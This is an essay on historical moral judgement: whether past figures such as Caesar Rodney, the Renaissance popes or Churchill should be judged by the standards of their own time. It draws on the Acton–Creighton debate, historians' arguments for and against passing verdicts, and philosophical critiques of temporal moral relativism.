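# Should people of past centuries be judged by the moral standards of their own time?

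## What it means to judge people by the standards of their time

Historical contextualism is the view that moral judgement of past people should depend, in whole or in part, on the norms of their time. Most people encounter it when someone criticises a historical figure for owning slaves, persecuting heretics or beating schoolchildren, and someone else replies that it is only fair to judge people by the standards of their day. Philosophers disagree about whether this reply works, and historians disagree about whether moral judgement is part of their job.

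A dispute over a statue of Caesar Rodney (1728–1784) in Delaware is typical of this debate. Rodney cast the vote that put Delaware behind the Declaration of Independence in July 1776. He also held slaves. Wilmington took down his statue in 2020. In 2026 it went on display in Washington for the country's 250th anniversary, and that July state leaders still had not decided what to do with it afterwards. Brandon Brice, treasurer of the state's Republican Party, wants it reinstalled. "Any person of influence had slaves," he told Spotlight Delaware (2026). Shané Darby, a Wilmington city council member, had already argued in WHYY's *‘Who deserves to be remembered’* that enslaving another human being is wrong and that people should stop idolising the men who did it.

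Brice's remark is, on its face, a claim about how common slaveholding was. A moral conclusion requires a further premise, and defenders of historical figures supply different ones. Some mean that slaveholding was not wrong in the 1770s, others that it was wrong but a man brought up with it is not much to blame. The Delaware author Tabler, who wants people to hold the founders to "the standards of the time they lived in", calls slavery evil in the same post, so he presumably does not think it was acceptable then. The historian Bill Knightly instead told WHYY that Rodney has a better record on slavery than Washington or Jefferson, which may be true but leaves open how bad all three records were. In *Don't We Have To Judge People By The Standards Of Their Time?*, the historian Bartram (2020) observes that many who use the phrase want it to block moral judgement of any sort.

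Judging people by the standards of their time does not necessarily excuse them. In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, June 23, 2023 (On Historical Judgement)* (2023), a historian of the ancient world points out that the Romans themselves thought badly of the dictator Sulla. The columnist Mona Charen grants that it may be unfair to hold the Confederate general Robert E. Lee to modern standards, but finds that he also fell short of the standards of his own day. It also matters whose standards count, since the people Rodney enslaved lived in the eighteenth century too.

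### Acts, people, characters, institutions and honours

People in these disputes often judge different things. The historian Nicole Belolan went through Rodney's papers for the City of Wilmington's *Caesar Rodney, Slavery, and Enslavement* and found records that give an example of each.

In December 1767 Rodney paid £150 for a woman named Jude, her two children and two horses. Someone can judge whether it was wrong to buy Jude and her children while knowing very little about what Rodney was thinking, because that question is about the act.

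Whether Rodney is to blame for the purchase is a question about responsibility, so his state of mind matters a good deal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that people who do wrong are blameworthy only if they also meet conditions on what they knew and could control. Rodney was seventeen when he inherited the family property, and his family had held slaves for generations. On the other hand, a group of Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, had written a protest against slavery in 1688. Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, while Rodney was still alive, and his neighbour John Dickinson, also a slaveholder, drafted a weaker one for Delaware.

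Judging Rodney's character is a separate matter. In April 1776 his brother Thomas wrote to him that the people on his farms were pleading not to be sold. Rodney answered that they had behaved badly in the past and that he had "lost all confidence in, and almost all affection or feeling for them." One angry letter is weak evidence that he was callous, but a month before his death he also sold a woman named Joice and her son, which separated her from two other children. His will is slight evidence against callousness, since it freed a few elderly people at once and set dates for freeing the rest. Timothy Wellbeck of Temple University was judging Rodney's character when he said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Rodney had "components of character not worth celebrating".

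We can also judge institutions. Chattel slavery made people into property on grounds of race and passed that condition on to their children. It would have been just as unjust if every slaveholder in Delaware had been gentle. Newspapers often say that Rodney enslaved 200 people, and Belolan could document 26, but slavery was unjust whichever number is right. Judging institutions risks overlooking the people who ran them. Gilbert reports in *The Same World for All of Us* that the historian Donald Bloxham treats historical context as one of the causes of what people did, and concludes that historians should hold past people responsible rather than blame their cultures.

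The last question is whether to honour the person. Wilmington put up Rodney's statue in 1923, long after his death, and people living today have to decide whether to put it up again. Charen argues that Lee's defenders confuse significance with honour, and that his enormous importance is no reason for a monument. In *It was a Different Time*, the philosophers Archer and Matheson examine what they call the different-time defence, the public argument that figures such as Winston Churchill should keep their honours because nobody should judge them by today's standards. They point out that clearing someone of blame does not show that anyone should celebrate him.

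A person could consistently think that buying Jude was wrong, that Rodney was only partly to blame for it, that he was no crueller than his neighbours, and that the statue should stay in storage. These judgments answer four different questions, and much of the heated argument in such cases comes from people who answer one and think they have answered another.

### Justification, excuse and exemption

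One way to answer an accusation is to offer a justification, a reason why an act that is ordinarily wrong was not wrong in the circumstances. Forgery is usually wrong, but most people would say that someone in 1850 was right to forge a travel pass so that an enslaved family could escape.

To excuse someone is to accept that the act was wrong but deny that the person is to blame, or at least fully to blame. Archer and Matheson give the example of someone who sets off a bomb by pressing a button, with no reasonable way of knowing what the button did. The explosion is bad, but the person has done nothing to deserve blame.

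An exemption concerns the person more than the deed. It applies to someone who should not be blamed at all because they lack the basic capacity to understand moral reasons and act on them, such as a toddler who hurts a baby. People who grew up as child soldiers come close to this, and the philosopher Bierson (2020), in *Judgment, Condemnation, and Historical Context*, uses them to ask how far upbringing can free someone from blame. He contrasts what brutal indoctrination does to a child's conscience with "simply growing up in a society with a high tolerance for evil".

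"He was a man of his time" can be meant as an exemption, a justification or an excuse. An exemption would not help Rodney's admirers, because it would rule out praise as well as blame, and they want to credit him for the ride to Philadelphia. A justification would conflict with what Tabler and others freely admit about slavery. That leaves an excuse, which is probably what most people mean.

Charlie Copeland, a former head of the state's Republican Party, defended Rodney differently, arguing to WHYY that his bill to ban the import of slaves mitigates his use of slave labour. Copeland is weighing a good deed against a bad one. Even if his argument succeeds, it gives no reason to think Rodney less to blame for buying Jude, which he did in the same year he proposed the ban.

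### Understanding the past and passing verdicts on it

Almost everyone in the debate accepts contextualism as a method. To know what people in the past meant and what they thought they were doing, a reader has to learn their words and assumptions. Rodney's papers call his farms plantations, a word that makes modern readers assume slave labour. Rodney's farms did have slaves, but as Belolan's report explains, an eighteenth-century plantation was often just a large farm, with or without them. Copeland takes the ban on importing slaves as evidence that Rodney was an early abolitionist, but Belolan rejects the label, reserving it for people who wanted to free all slaves immediately and unconditionally. A reader needs to know the period to tell whether a man opposed imports because he disliked slavery or because fewer imports kept up the price of the people he already owned.

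Putting people in historical context is a method for understanding them, and it leaves the moral verdict open. State Senator Eric Buckson asks for this kind of context in Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmaker wants plan on what happens after Caesar Rodney statue's display* (2026), when he calls for a display that covers slavery "and what it meant back then". A visitor could read every panel and come away thinking worse of Rodney. Historical contextualism proper is a rule for reaching the verdict, under which the norms of the period should help decide what we think of the person once we know the facts. The historian behind ACOUP accepts the method but rejects the rule. He holds that historians should learn to see the world through value systems they do not share, and that they may then judge by their own values as long as they say openly which values those are.

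The word "presentism" covers two different charges. One is about method, and it means reading present-day ideas into people who did not have them. ACOUP gives the example of Johann Gustav Droysen and William Tarn, historians of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries who credited Alexander the Great with something like modern Europe's justifications for empire. Alexander does not seem to have held any such ideas, so they got him wrong. Their admiration for him is irrelevant to this charge.

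In moral judgment, presentism means judging past people by present-day values. An essay from the Canadian Philosophical Association sets out the view that this is a fallacy, in connection with schools that set out to Christianise indigenous children. But whether it is a fallacy is the question in dispute, and calling it presentism doesn't settle that. An UnHerd article sensibly argues that it is wrong to misrepresent what earlier generations did and why, but that some of what they did really was repulsive. A critic of Rodney who describes the 1767 bill of sale accurately and then condemns the purchase is guilty of presentism only in the disputed sense of judging him by present-day values.

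Historical method is sometimes hard to separate from moral judgement. *Causal Explanation and Moral Judgement* is about why historians' moral judgements sometimes influence their accounts of causes. A historian could write that Rodney separated Joice from her children, or that a sale separated them. Both sentences fit the records, but they give different impressions of who was responsible.

### The surgeon and the slaveholder

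The hardest part of the debate is about ignorance. Bierson describes a seventeenth-century doctor who performs amputations without sterilising his instruments. A surgeon who did that today would be grossly negligent, but the earlier doctor knew nothing of germs and had no reason to think boiling a saw would help. He even had reason to hurry, since he would have believed that a slow amputation gave infection more time to spread.

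Another slaveholder might have no such gap in his knowledge. He knows that the people he holds feel pain and grief, that they would leave if they could, and that a sale will separate a mother from her children, but he thinks all of this is permissible. Rodney was close to this position in 1776, with his brother's letter in front of him.

The surgeon suffers from factual ignorance. He is missing a fact about the physical world, so he does not see that he is doing harm. If he learned that patients survive more often when the instruments are clean, he would start cleaning them, because he already wanted his patients to live. The slaveholder suffers from moral ignorance, which means not knowing that an act is wrong despite knowing the relevant non-moral facts, so there is no missing fact to show him.

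That is why the surgeon is easy to excuse. He could have made his mistake while caring about his patients as much as any doctor should, and nobody could reasonably have expected him to discover germs by himself. But a surgeon in 1900 who had never bothered to read about antiseptics would be guilty of culpable ignorance, meaning ignorance he is to blame for.

Philosophers disagree about whether the same reasoning excuses the slaveholder. Some think that if nobody could reasonably have expected him to see that slavery was wrong, blaming him is as unfair as blaming the surgeon. Others reply that failing to see that other people's suffering counts is already a way of not caring about them, or that anyone could see the evil of slavery, unlike the existence of germs.

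Real slaveholders were seldom such pure cases. Belolan mentions a belief among white people that the enslaved could not cope with sudden freedom. That was a claim of fact, but it was false and very convenient for the people who believed it. Anyone who wants to excuse a slaveholder has to work out how much of his ignorance was factual, how much was moral, and how much of either he maintained because it suited him.

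Even for the pure case there are four main positions. The first is to give no verdict. Some historians take this position, and *Historians and moral evaluations* lists several of their reasons, including that their job is only to find facts. Scarre argues at book length in *Judging the Past* that nothing in principle bars people today from judging. The other three positions are held by those who do judge, and who disagree about whether the period's standards affect how wrong the act was, how much the person is to blame, or neither.

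| Position | The slaveholder's act | The slaveholder |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention: historians should describe and explain, and leave moral judgement out | No verdict | No verdict |
| Temporal moral relativism: the standards dominant when an act was done determine whether it was wrong | Not wrong, if those standards allowed it | Not to blame, since there was no wrong to answer for |
| Blame relativism: wrongness stays the same over time, but blameworthiness varies | Wrong | Not to blame, or less so, if nobody could reasonably have expected him to see the wrong |
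| Rejection of the excuse: the beliefs of an age excuse little | Wrong | To blame, even though most people around him agreed with him |

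## The case for understanding the past without judging it

Few historians who decline to judge the dead are relativists. The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield was a Christian with a strong sense of sin. Marc Bloch, a French medievalist, wrote his objections to moral judgement during the German occupation, not long before the Gestapo shot him for his work in the Resistance. They thought judging was bad for history, or that historians were the wrong people to do it. These are separate objections, so a good reply to one may not answer the other.

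### Reasons for giving no verdict

Bloch feared that historians who pass judgment on the past lose their taste for explaining it. In *The Historian's Craft* he grants that a historian and a judge have the same first duty, to find out honestly what happened. But the judge must then pass sentence, which requires a scale of values that no amount of evidence can supply, while a historian can stop once he has explained what happened. Bloch begged the admirers and enemies of Robespierre to tell him simply what Robespierre was. He also argued that early chemists would not have learned much about gases if they had divided them into good ones, like oxygen, and bad ones, like chlorine.

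In lectures he gave in 1961, E. H. Carr, the historian of Soviet Russia, similarly argued that someone who arrives with a fixed moral standard already has answers to questions that a historian should keep asking. Carr thought that moral standards themselves have a history. The word "liberty", for example, is like a cheque with the amount left blank, because everyone may favour liberty, but who gets how much of it varies from period to period.

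The dead also cannot answer a charge. The 1960s American Heritage essay *Should The Historian Make Moral Judgments?* points out that nobody can cross-examine the witnesses to Caesar's murder. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce raised an objection that would stand even if the archives were complete. He wrote that courts exist to deal with people who are alive and dangerous, and that past people have already faced the tribunal of their own day, so nobody can condemn them a second time.

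Butterfield doubted that anyone has the authority to judge another person. According to *Conservatism in Britain* (Partisan Review, 1957), his case begins with original sin. All people are sinners, and the moral differences between them are trifling by comparison. To grade the sinners, historians would have to work out everything that removed or reduced a stranger's responsibility, but they can see only his outward behaviour. Butterfield thought they should not judge even if they could do this, because the wish to judge is a wish for illegitimate power over people and makes them harder to understand. He let historians say that certain kinds of act are wrong, but he held that the only person anyone may properly judge is himself. *Conservatism in Britain* reports his conclusion that the kind of judgement some historians wanted "is possible only to God."

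Little of Butterfield's argument is specific to the past. If a stranger's inner life is too hard to judge, it is also too hard to judge in a criminal trial today. Anyone who accepts the argument in full has to stop judging living politicians as well as dead ones.

A more modest version of the same worry is based on historians' record. American Heritage notes that Catholic historians defended the persecution of Protestants, Protestant historians looked calmly on the persecution of Catholics, and national historians nearly always sided with their own nation. This poor record is a reason to distrust historians' verdicts, whatever one thinks about sin.

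The last reason is that moral judgments add nothing to knowledge. According to American Heritage, readers who do not already know that Hitler was a moral monster will not learn it from a historian, and those who do know it do not need to be told. Carr asked what good it would do anyone today to denounce the sins of Charlemagne.

Carr still wanted historians to make moral judgements, but about institutions, policies and societies instead of individuals. He said a historian will not pass judgement on the individual slave-owner but may condemn a slave-owning society. One of his practical arguments was that blaming one person can excuse everyone else. He thought Germans of his day were glad to hear about Hitler's personal wickedness because it spared them a judgement on the society that produced him. His other argument was that praising individuals can also excuse a society, since defenders of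 slavery had constantly pointed to high-minded slave-owners. Both are good arguments against judging *only* individuals, but neither gives a reason to stop blaming individuals once we have also blamed their society.

### Acton and Creighton, 1887

The classic quarrel on the subject began with a book review. Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman and the first editor of the *English Historical Review*, published the third and fourth volumes of his history of the papacy in 1887 and asked Lord Acton to review them for the journal. Acton, a Catholic and a liberal, had spent years in conflict with his church over papal power. He had also fallen out painfully with his old teacher, the historian Ignaz von Döllinger, who told him he made too little allowance for different times and honest ignorance. Acton described himself in an 1883 note, quoted in a VQR essay about him, as "absolutely alone in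 my essential ethical position."

Creighton's new volumes reached the Borgia pope Alexander VI. In his preface, which VQR also quotes, he called the period one of the most ignoble in papal history but said it would be unfair to single out the popes from their surroundings. He thought it "neither necessary to moralize at every turn" nor fitting to look down on people who had played a large part in European affairs.

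Acton's first draft of the review was severe, and he and Creighton exchanged letters about it that spring. *The Correspondence between Lord Acton and Bishop Creighton* (1940) records that a Creighton letter is missing at a crucial point. Readers know what it said only from Acton's answer of 5 April, which is the central letter in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*.

Acton opens his case against Creighton with a complaint about accuracy. He cannot understand how a historian could describe the later medieval papacy as tolerant and enlightened, and he says that whether Creighton likes the Inquisition is beside the point. From Innocent III in the thirteenth century to the time of the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus, popes had set up a system of persecution with its own tribunal, officials and laws. Creighton had written as though the torture chamber and the stake were not there, rather than arguing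 that the heretics deserved them.

Acton wants historians to hold everyone to one moral code and to judge each person by their worst act. A court hangs a man for a proven crime even if he was a good husband or a good poet. John Calvin may have been one of the greatest writers in the world, but for Acton the burning of the heretic Servetus outweighs all nine folio volumes of Calvin's works. Acton allows no exceptions because he expects them to spread. A historian who lowers the standard for genius or rank will soon lower it for party or religion, and after that no one can use history to settle anything.

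Acton would not presume that popes and kings had done no wrong. He says any presumption should be against people who hold power, and should grow with their power, because "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely," the sentence that made his letter famous. He also argues that historians have to hold rulers responsible because the law rarely does so while they are alive. People would hang a nobody like Ravaillac, who murdered Henry IV of France, he says, yet they spare Elizabeth I, who was said to have asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots.

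Acton calls the appeal to a person's date "the chronological plea" and allows it "some little value in a limited sphere of instances." A historian can use it to say that a man did not know right from wrong only if the man lived before Columbus and Copernicus and also could not have known. He thinks the plea can hardly apply at the centre of Christendom fifteen hundred years after Christ, because he takes Christianity to be chiefly a system of ethics and sees little change in those ethics between St John and the Victorians. On this view, living before Columbus does not excuse the popes who built the Inquisition, because they had read the same gospels as Acton.

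This is the weakest part of the letter. Acton sent Creighton a set of canons for historians with it, and in one of them he wrote that the notion of conscience is scarcely older than 1700 and that of veracity scarcely older than their own day. If so, much had changed since St John, including the two things Acton most wanted to judge people by. He could answer that a person needs no theory of conscience to know that burning people is wrong. The canons rank homicide as the greatest crime, and according to VQR, he chose murder as his measure because he thought everyone agreed about it, but the popes did not regard executing a heretic as murder.

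Acton's letter to Creighton also uses Charles Borromeo, a papal minister whom the Church later made a saint, as a test case. A pope had persuaded an Italian government to put a price on the heads of subjects who had fled, presumably Protestants. When nobody claimed the money, Borromeo wrote to say that the pope was growing impatient. Every reason for leniency applied to Borromeo, including distance in time, high office and the reverence of devout people whom a harsh word would hurt. Acton asks Creighton what they should call him, and his own answer is clearly "assassin".

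Creighton replied to Acton on 9 April. He says that he entirely agrees with Acton's principles but allows for more casuistry. He argues that a man who does wrong for the sake of an institution still does wrong, but that this is not quite the same as doing it for himself. He compares a murderer who kills for gain with a careless doctor whose patient would probably have died anyway. He also points out that England once hanged sheep-stealers because people thought sheep-stealing had to be severely put down. Similarly, men who sincerely believed that heresy threatened society made an intellectual mistake, which was not necessarily a moral crime. He looks at the statesmen of the past with pity and asks, "who am I that I should condemn them?"

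Apart from that last question, Creighton is excusing people rather than declining to judge them. He judges Calvin's error to be far greater than Innocent III's. He had meant that Sixtus IV, who authorised the Spanish Inquisition, was following official routine, but he now thinks that Acton is right and that Sixtus "knew better."

He came closer to actually withholding judgment in a letter to another friend, which American Heritage quotes. He says he tries to put himself in people's place and to let the course of events pronounce the verdict. Acton's view was no doubt more logical, he adds, but it would turn history into "a dreary record of crimes to which I am unequal." This is a strange policy for a clergyman, since events favour whoever won. In one of his canons, Acton tells historians to put conscience above success.

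Acton softened his review before it appeared that year, but he still wrote that Creighton wished to pass through scenes of passion with "a suspended judgment, a divided jury, and a pair of white gloves." Creighton deserves credit for printing it.

Most historians sided with Creighton. Henry Charles Lea, the leading American scholar of the Inquisition, attacked Acton's view in his presidential address to the American Historical Association in 1903. Lea said that a historian who wants to be a judge "should not try a case by a code unknown to the defendant." This is an objection to unfair judgment, and it would still allow historians to condemn people for breaking a moral code they knew.

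### Whether a historian can avoid judging

Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, doubted that historians could avoid moral judgment. In *Historical Inevitability* (1954) he argues that they write about people with purposes and motives, and that the ordinary words for what people do already carry some evaluation. An example often credited to him compares four statements about Nazi rule: that the country was depopulated, that millions of people died, that millions were killed, and that millions were massacred. All four are true. The last condemns the most and is also the most accurate, because the others leave out either that someone did the killing or that it was deliberate and the victims were defenseless, so a historian who chose "died" to stay neutral would tell readers less.

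Carr read Berlin as requiring historians to judge Charlemagne and Napoleon. Berlin later protested that he did not want historians to preach. He meant that they could not keep judgement out of their language and would write worse history if they tried.

Historians who claimed not to judge have often proved him right. William Prescott, the Boston historian of the Spanish conquests, wrote in the 1840s that readers should not judge the conquistadors by nineteenth-century standards. He then called the Aztecs a fierce and brutal race, and suggested that Providence had beneficently handed their land to others. The preacher Theodore Parker said at the time that Prescott had slipped from explaining a crime to defending it. Carr is open to the same criticism. He observed that historians of industrial Britain describe child labour and then treat such things as part of the cost of progress, and he expected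 to write about Stalin's collectivisation of the peasants in the same way. He admitted that the people who suffer rarely get the benefit. Calling their suffering a cost of something worth having is already a moral judgement, and a fairly lenient one.

Donald Bloxham's *History and Morality* (2020) makes the fullest recent case against abstaining from moral judgment, and its argument depends on what historians mean by context. They often contrast context with causes, as if putting a man in his period were gentler than saying why he did something. Bloxham thinks there is no real difference. The historian Daniel Woolf (2020), in a review of the book and its companion volume, quotes an example from the companion. If Jill kissed Jane out of love, then love is part of what caused the kiss, and someone could just as well call it the context.

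If that is right, living in a persecuting age was one cause of what a pope did, and his decision to sign the order was another. The first does not cancel the second, just as Jill's being in love does not mean that she did not kiss anyone. This is why Bloxham holds, as Gilbert reports, that responsibility stays with the people who acted, which is nearly the opposite of Carr's proposal.

Bloxham's argument works well against anyone who blames the age alone for what a person did, but less well against a defender who says the age made it harder to act otherwise. A threat is also only one cause of what a frightened man does, yet it may excuse him a good deal. Bloxham shows that context leaves a person some responsibility, but how much depends on what the context did to him, and showing that it was only one cause does not settle that.

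Bloxham concludes that historians cannot disengage their moral faculties when they study history, and should not aspire to. Woolf thinks philosophers would object that these are two different claims. Historians may be unable to avoid moral reactions and still have good reason to restrain them, just as a referee who cannot help supporting a team should try not to let it show. Berlin's argument about language has the same gap, since it shows only that some evaluation is unavoidable. A historian who abstains from moral judgment can accept that and still keep evaluation to a minimum.

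### How the replies fare against each reason

Of the three, Berlin has the best answer to the charge that judging distorts explanation. Bloch's gases have no intentions, so a chemist loses nothing by leaving out good and evil, but a historian who leaves out cruelty may fail to say what happened. Acton's answer was more specific. According to VQR, he charged that Creighton's history was too gentle with the popes to explain why the Reformation came about. Bloxham would add that finding out why someone acted and finding out how far he was responsible are largely the same inquiry. But Bloch's worry is still partly justified. Acton's rule of judging people by their worst act is a poor guide to Calvin, whose nine folios influenced Europe far more than the death of Servetus did. And a writer can use the word "massacre" where it is accurate without ranking the killers by wickedness.

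Acton also addresses the problem that the dead cannot speak for themselves, telling historians in his canons to work from letters and "let a man criminate himself." This works for popes and ministers, who left archives full of their own words, but not for people who left only one line in a court record. In their case the caution of those who refuse to judge is reasonable, especially about motives. Bloxham rejects the idea that only someone who was there can judge, and he is surely right, since juries judge events they did not witness. Berlin doesn't address the problem directly, but the dead can't dispute a description any more than they can a verdict. Acton's point about rulers answers Croce's claim that past people have already had their trial, because nobody ever tried Innocent III, for example.

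Acton answers the charge that historians lack authority by saying that he needs none, because he appeals only to "the common, even the vulgar, code". Lea denied that any such code existed for all ages. Berlin's position is safer, since he relies on the authority of anyone who can tell killing from massacre. Bloxham separates judging past acts from believing that the modern West is superior to past societies in every respect, and he rejects that belief. This makes judging somewhat less arrogant, but it doesn't change historians' poor record, which is a strong reason for them to give their evidence in enough detail for readers to disagree.

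Acton is least convincing on whether verdicts are useful. In his inaugural lecture at Cambridge in 1895 he spoke of "the undying penalty which history has the power to inflict on wrong", but in his canons of 1887 he wrote that history provides no penalties for wrong. The canons seem nearer the truth, because the dead do not suffer from a bad reputation. His example of Borromeo suggests a better answer. People still prayed to Borromeo and schools still taught from his works, so a judgement on him mattered to the living. Bloxham's defence is similar. In describing his *History and Morality*, the publisher stresses that history is a source of identity, pride and shame today. Berlin does not need to show that verdicts are useful, because he claims only that describing the past involves some evaluation.

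Even so, the complaint that judging the past is futile is partly right. Readers learn nothing from being told that slavery was evil. They need a historian to tell them who signed an order, what he had been told and whether anyone objected. Once they know that, most can judge for themselves.

American Heritage shows how hard it is to avoid judging people of the past. It calls slavery an unmitigated evil and says it would be absurd to pass moral judgement on slaveholders, which is close to Carr's position. It then judges them anyway, saying they were "neither better nor worse than we are." That judgement may be true, but it needs as much evidence as a harsher one. The essay's main evidence is that generations of good Christian people accepted slavery, and this doesn't count the people they enslaved.

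### The quarrel over presentism since 2022

Presidents of the American Historical Association have kept returning to this subject since Lea. In his 1975 presidential address, *History as a Moral Science*, Gordon Wright argued for bringing the moral dimension back, but conceded that the idea went against most historians' training and probably their instincts.

In August 2022 James Sweet, a historian of Africa and the slave trade who was then the association's president, published a column in its magazine entitled "Is History History?" He complained that historians increasingly read the past through present-day concerns such as race, gender and capitalism, and that this kind of history often ignored the values of people in their own times. He also worried that fewer students were working on periods before 1800. His examples included the *New York Times*'s 1619 Project, which puts slavery at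 the centre of American history, and African American visitors to Elmina Castle in Ghana, a slave-trading fort from which very few captives went to North America. He also criticised conservative Supreme Court justices for their use of history.

Many historians took the column as an attack on colleagues who study race and slavery, and Sweet apologised within two days. Joan Scott, a historian of gender, replied in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* that history has always been bound up with politics.

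The column combined several complaints that should be considered separately. If visitors to Elmina believe that most African Americans' ancestors passed through it, they are wrong, and a historian should correct them. A shortage of medievalists is a problem about what people study. Neither complaint shows that condemning the slave trade is a mistake. To show that, someone who opposes judging the past would still need one of the reasons that Bloch, Butterfield or Carr gave.

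The Harvard historian David Armitage defends presentism in an essay published at about the same time, "In Defense of Presentism". He objects that historians use the word as an accusation without agreeing on what it means. Some use it for describing the past as progress towards the present, which he does not defend. Others use it for asking questions that matter now, which he thinks historians should do, because history can help people to live well only if it addresses present concerns. Woolf had already noticed a similar argument in *The History Manifesto* (2014), in which Armitage and Jo Guldi call for a more politically engaged history. Armitage's defence is mostly about which questions historians ask. A historian could study slavery because of present-day racism, as he recommends, and still decline to say how much any slaveholder was to blame.

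Woolf guessed in 2020 that most historians still opposed judging the past by present standards, but that a growing number thought moral neutrality had made the discipline irrelevant. The federal government took a side in March 2025, when President Trump signed an order, "Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History", telling the Interior Department to make sure that its monuments and markers do not "inappropriately disparage Americans past or living." The American Historical Association objected. Anyone applying the order will run into Berlin's problem, because even if a marker records Caesar Rodney's purchase of Jude and her children without comment, most people who read it will think less of him.

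## The case that moral standards themselves change with the times

According to temporal moral relativism, whether an act was wrong depends on the moral standards that were dominant at the time. A relativist therefore does judge the past, unlike Bloch or Butterfield. If the dominant standards of 1767 allowed people to buy slaves, then Rodney did nothing wrong when he bought Jude and her children, and a visitor who thinks less of him for it is mistaken.

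Archer and Matheson ask whether this is what people mean when they defend Churchill. During the Bengal famine of 1943, which may have killed millions, Churchill ordered India to keep exporting food and diverted supplies meant for Bengal to British soldiers who already had plenty. A relativist defence of him would go like this:

1. A moral judgement about an act is true only if it fits the moral standards that were dominant at the time of the act.
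2. By the standards dominant in 1943, Churchill's orders were not wrong.
3. Therefore, it is not true that Churchill's orders were wrong.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Premise 2 is a claim about history. Premise 1 is philosophical, and it claims much more than that customs matter. In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), Gilbert Harman points out that Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary ought to drive on the right in France, although both are following the same principle of driving on the side set by law and custom. Someone who thinks that morality never changes can accept this. A relativist has to say that the basic standards differ too, with no shared principle behind them.

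That is hard to say consistently. Harman considers a similar claim, that it is wrong for people to do what their own society's moral principles forbid. He finds it implausible and doubts that it is even a form of relativism, since it looks like one more moral principle for everyone to follow. Premise 1 has the same problem, because it applies to every century, including the many in which nobody believed it.

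### The wish not to assume that one's own age is superior

The best motive for relativism is a dislike of ethnocentrism, the belief that one's own culture is superior to others. People are tempted by this belief when they come across a society with different standards. Archer and Matheson explain that a relativist resists it by holding that our moral judgements are no more correct than those of other cultures, and that a temporal relativist takes the same view of other periods. They quote L. P. Hartley's line that the past is a foreign country.

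The motive is decent, but relativism is a poor way to act on it. A relativist cannot say that people today are right about slavery and that Rodney's contemporaries were wrong, but he also cannot say that people today are wrong about anything. On his view, whatever the dominant standards of 2026 permit is permissible in 2026, and anyone who objects is mistaken. Someone who thinks that eighteenth-century Delaware was wrong about slavery, and suspects that her own society is wrong about something equally serious, is a good deal humbler than the relativist. To suspect this, she has to believe in a standard that her society could fail to meet.

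Common opinion doesn't settle whether moral standards change with the times. The philosopher Catherine Wilson observes in *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?* that most of us spontaneously judge slavery, torture and gladiatorial combat in antiquity to have been wrong. However, *Relativism of Distance* (Gaitán and Viciana, 2018) reports that psychologists and experimental philosophers have found a good deal of relativism among ordinary people about things distant in space or time. Perhaps many people hold relativist views but make an exception for slavery.

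### Reformers, victims and the charge of unfairness

If relativism is true, moral reformers are wrong until they persuade enough people. The Quakers who protested against slavery at Germantown in 1688 called it wrong when most of their neighbours, as far as anyone can tell, accepted it. If relativism is true, the Quakers were mistaken, and a slaveholder could have refuted them by pointing out how many people agreed with him. Slavery would then have become wrong later, once enough people had come to share the Quakers' false belief. As Archer and Matheson note, a relativist also has no basis for praising people who resisted the standards of their time to fight for racial justice or women's rights.

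A relativist could answer that a society's standards are its basic principles, and that reformers usually appeal to these. The Germantown protest relied on the rule that people should treat others as they want to be treated, which its Christian readers also professed. So the Quakers could have been right by the standards of 1688. This is a good answer, but it does not help defend Rodney. If a society's standards include whatever follows from its basic principles, buying Jude may have violated the standards of 1767, even if every respectable family in Delaware did the same.

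A relativist also has to say whose standards were dominant. The Bengalis starving in 1943 presumably did not think Churchill's orders were permissible. Archer and Matheson conclude that premise 2 has to be about the standards of Britain, or perhaps only of the English ruling class. Even that version is doubtful, because the Viceroy of India called Churchill's attitude to the famine "negligent, hostile and contemptuous", and the British minister responsible for India said he saw little difference between Churchill's outlook and Hitler's.

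A story about medieval Japan shows why this is more than a problem of finding evidence. Samurai are said to have tested their swords before battle by trying to cut through a passer-by with one stroke. Fricker (2013) recounts in *Styles of Moral Relativism* how the philosophers Mary Midgley and Michele Moody-Adams used the story against relativism. A relativist who says the killings were acceptable in medieval Japan assumes that people there accepted them, and it's hard to believe that the passers-by did. Another philosopher, Neil Levy, says this amounts to letting the samurai "dictate what counts as morality for everyone".

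Fricker considers the worst case, in which the samurai were so powerful that nobody around them was in the habit of calling the killings murder. She thinks this unlikely, because anyone could see that they or their family might be next. She also argues that such power would have made the killings *count* as acceptable without making them acceptable. She compares the samurai to the Sicilian mafia. Few people are tempted to say that the mafia and its victims share a moral culture in which extortion is all right.

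A relativist could insist that the dominant standards are just the ones that prevailed, and that those were the samurai's. That is consistent, but the motive for relativism was a refusal to assume that one's own group is superior, and it is strange for that refusal to lead to siding with the samurai against the passer-by.

People who defend Churchill or Columbus usually complain that it is unfair to judge them by today's standards, and less often that the judgement is false. The historian Andrew Roberts, for example, calls it "completely illogical, ahistorical and unfair to natural justice". Archer and Matheson argue that this complaint creates a dilemma for the relativist. Calling something unfair is a moral judgement, and Roberts is judging something people do now. By premise 1, it is unfair only if it violates today's dominant standards. If most people today think it is fair to judge the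 past, the relativist has to agree with them. Defenders of Churchill often say they are resisting a widespread moral trend, so they can hardly count on today's standards for support. A relativist can avoid this dilemma by dropping the complaint about unfairness, but then he is no longer defending what Roberts and others say.

The relativist can reply that false accusations are wrong by today's standards, and that the accusation against Churchill is false if premises 1 and 2 are true. The accusation is then unfair by today's standards, though most people have failed to notice. But this reply works only if a society's standards include whatever follows from its general principles, not just what most people think about a particular practice. The same assumption makes it hard to defend Rodney, and a relativist who accepts it may have to admit that buying slaves was wrong in 1767.

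Archer and Matheson consider another argument a relativist could make, that it is unfair to blame people for not doing what was supererogatory by the standards of their time, meaning good but more than duty required. It would then be unfair to expect Churchill to have been better than those standards required. They point out that this is now a claim about blame, and that someone can make it while believing that the act was wrong. Roberts himself does not want to be a relativist, and says that refusing to judge past people morally would "let off the likes of Hitler and Stalin".

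### Harman's relativism about "ought"

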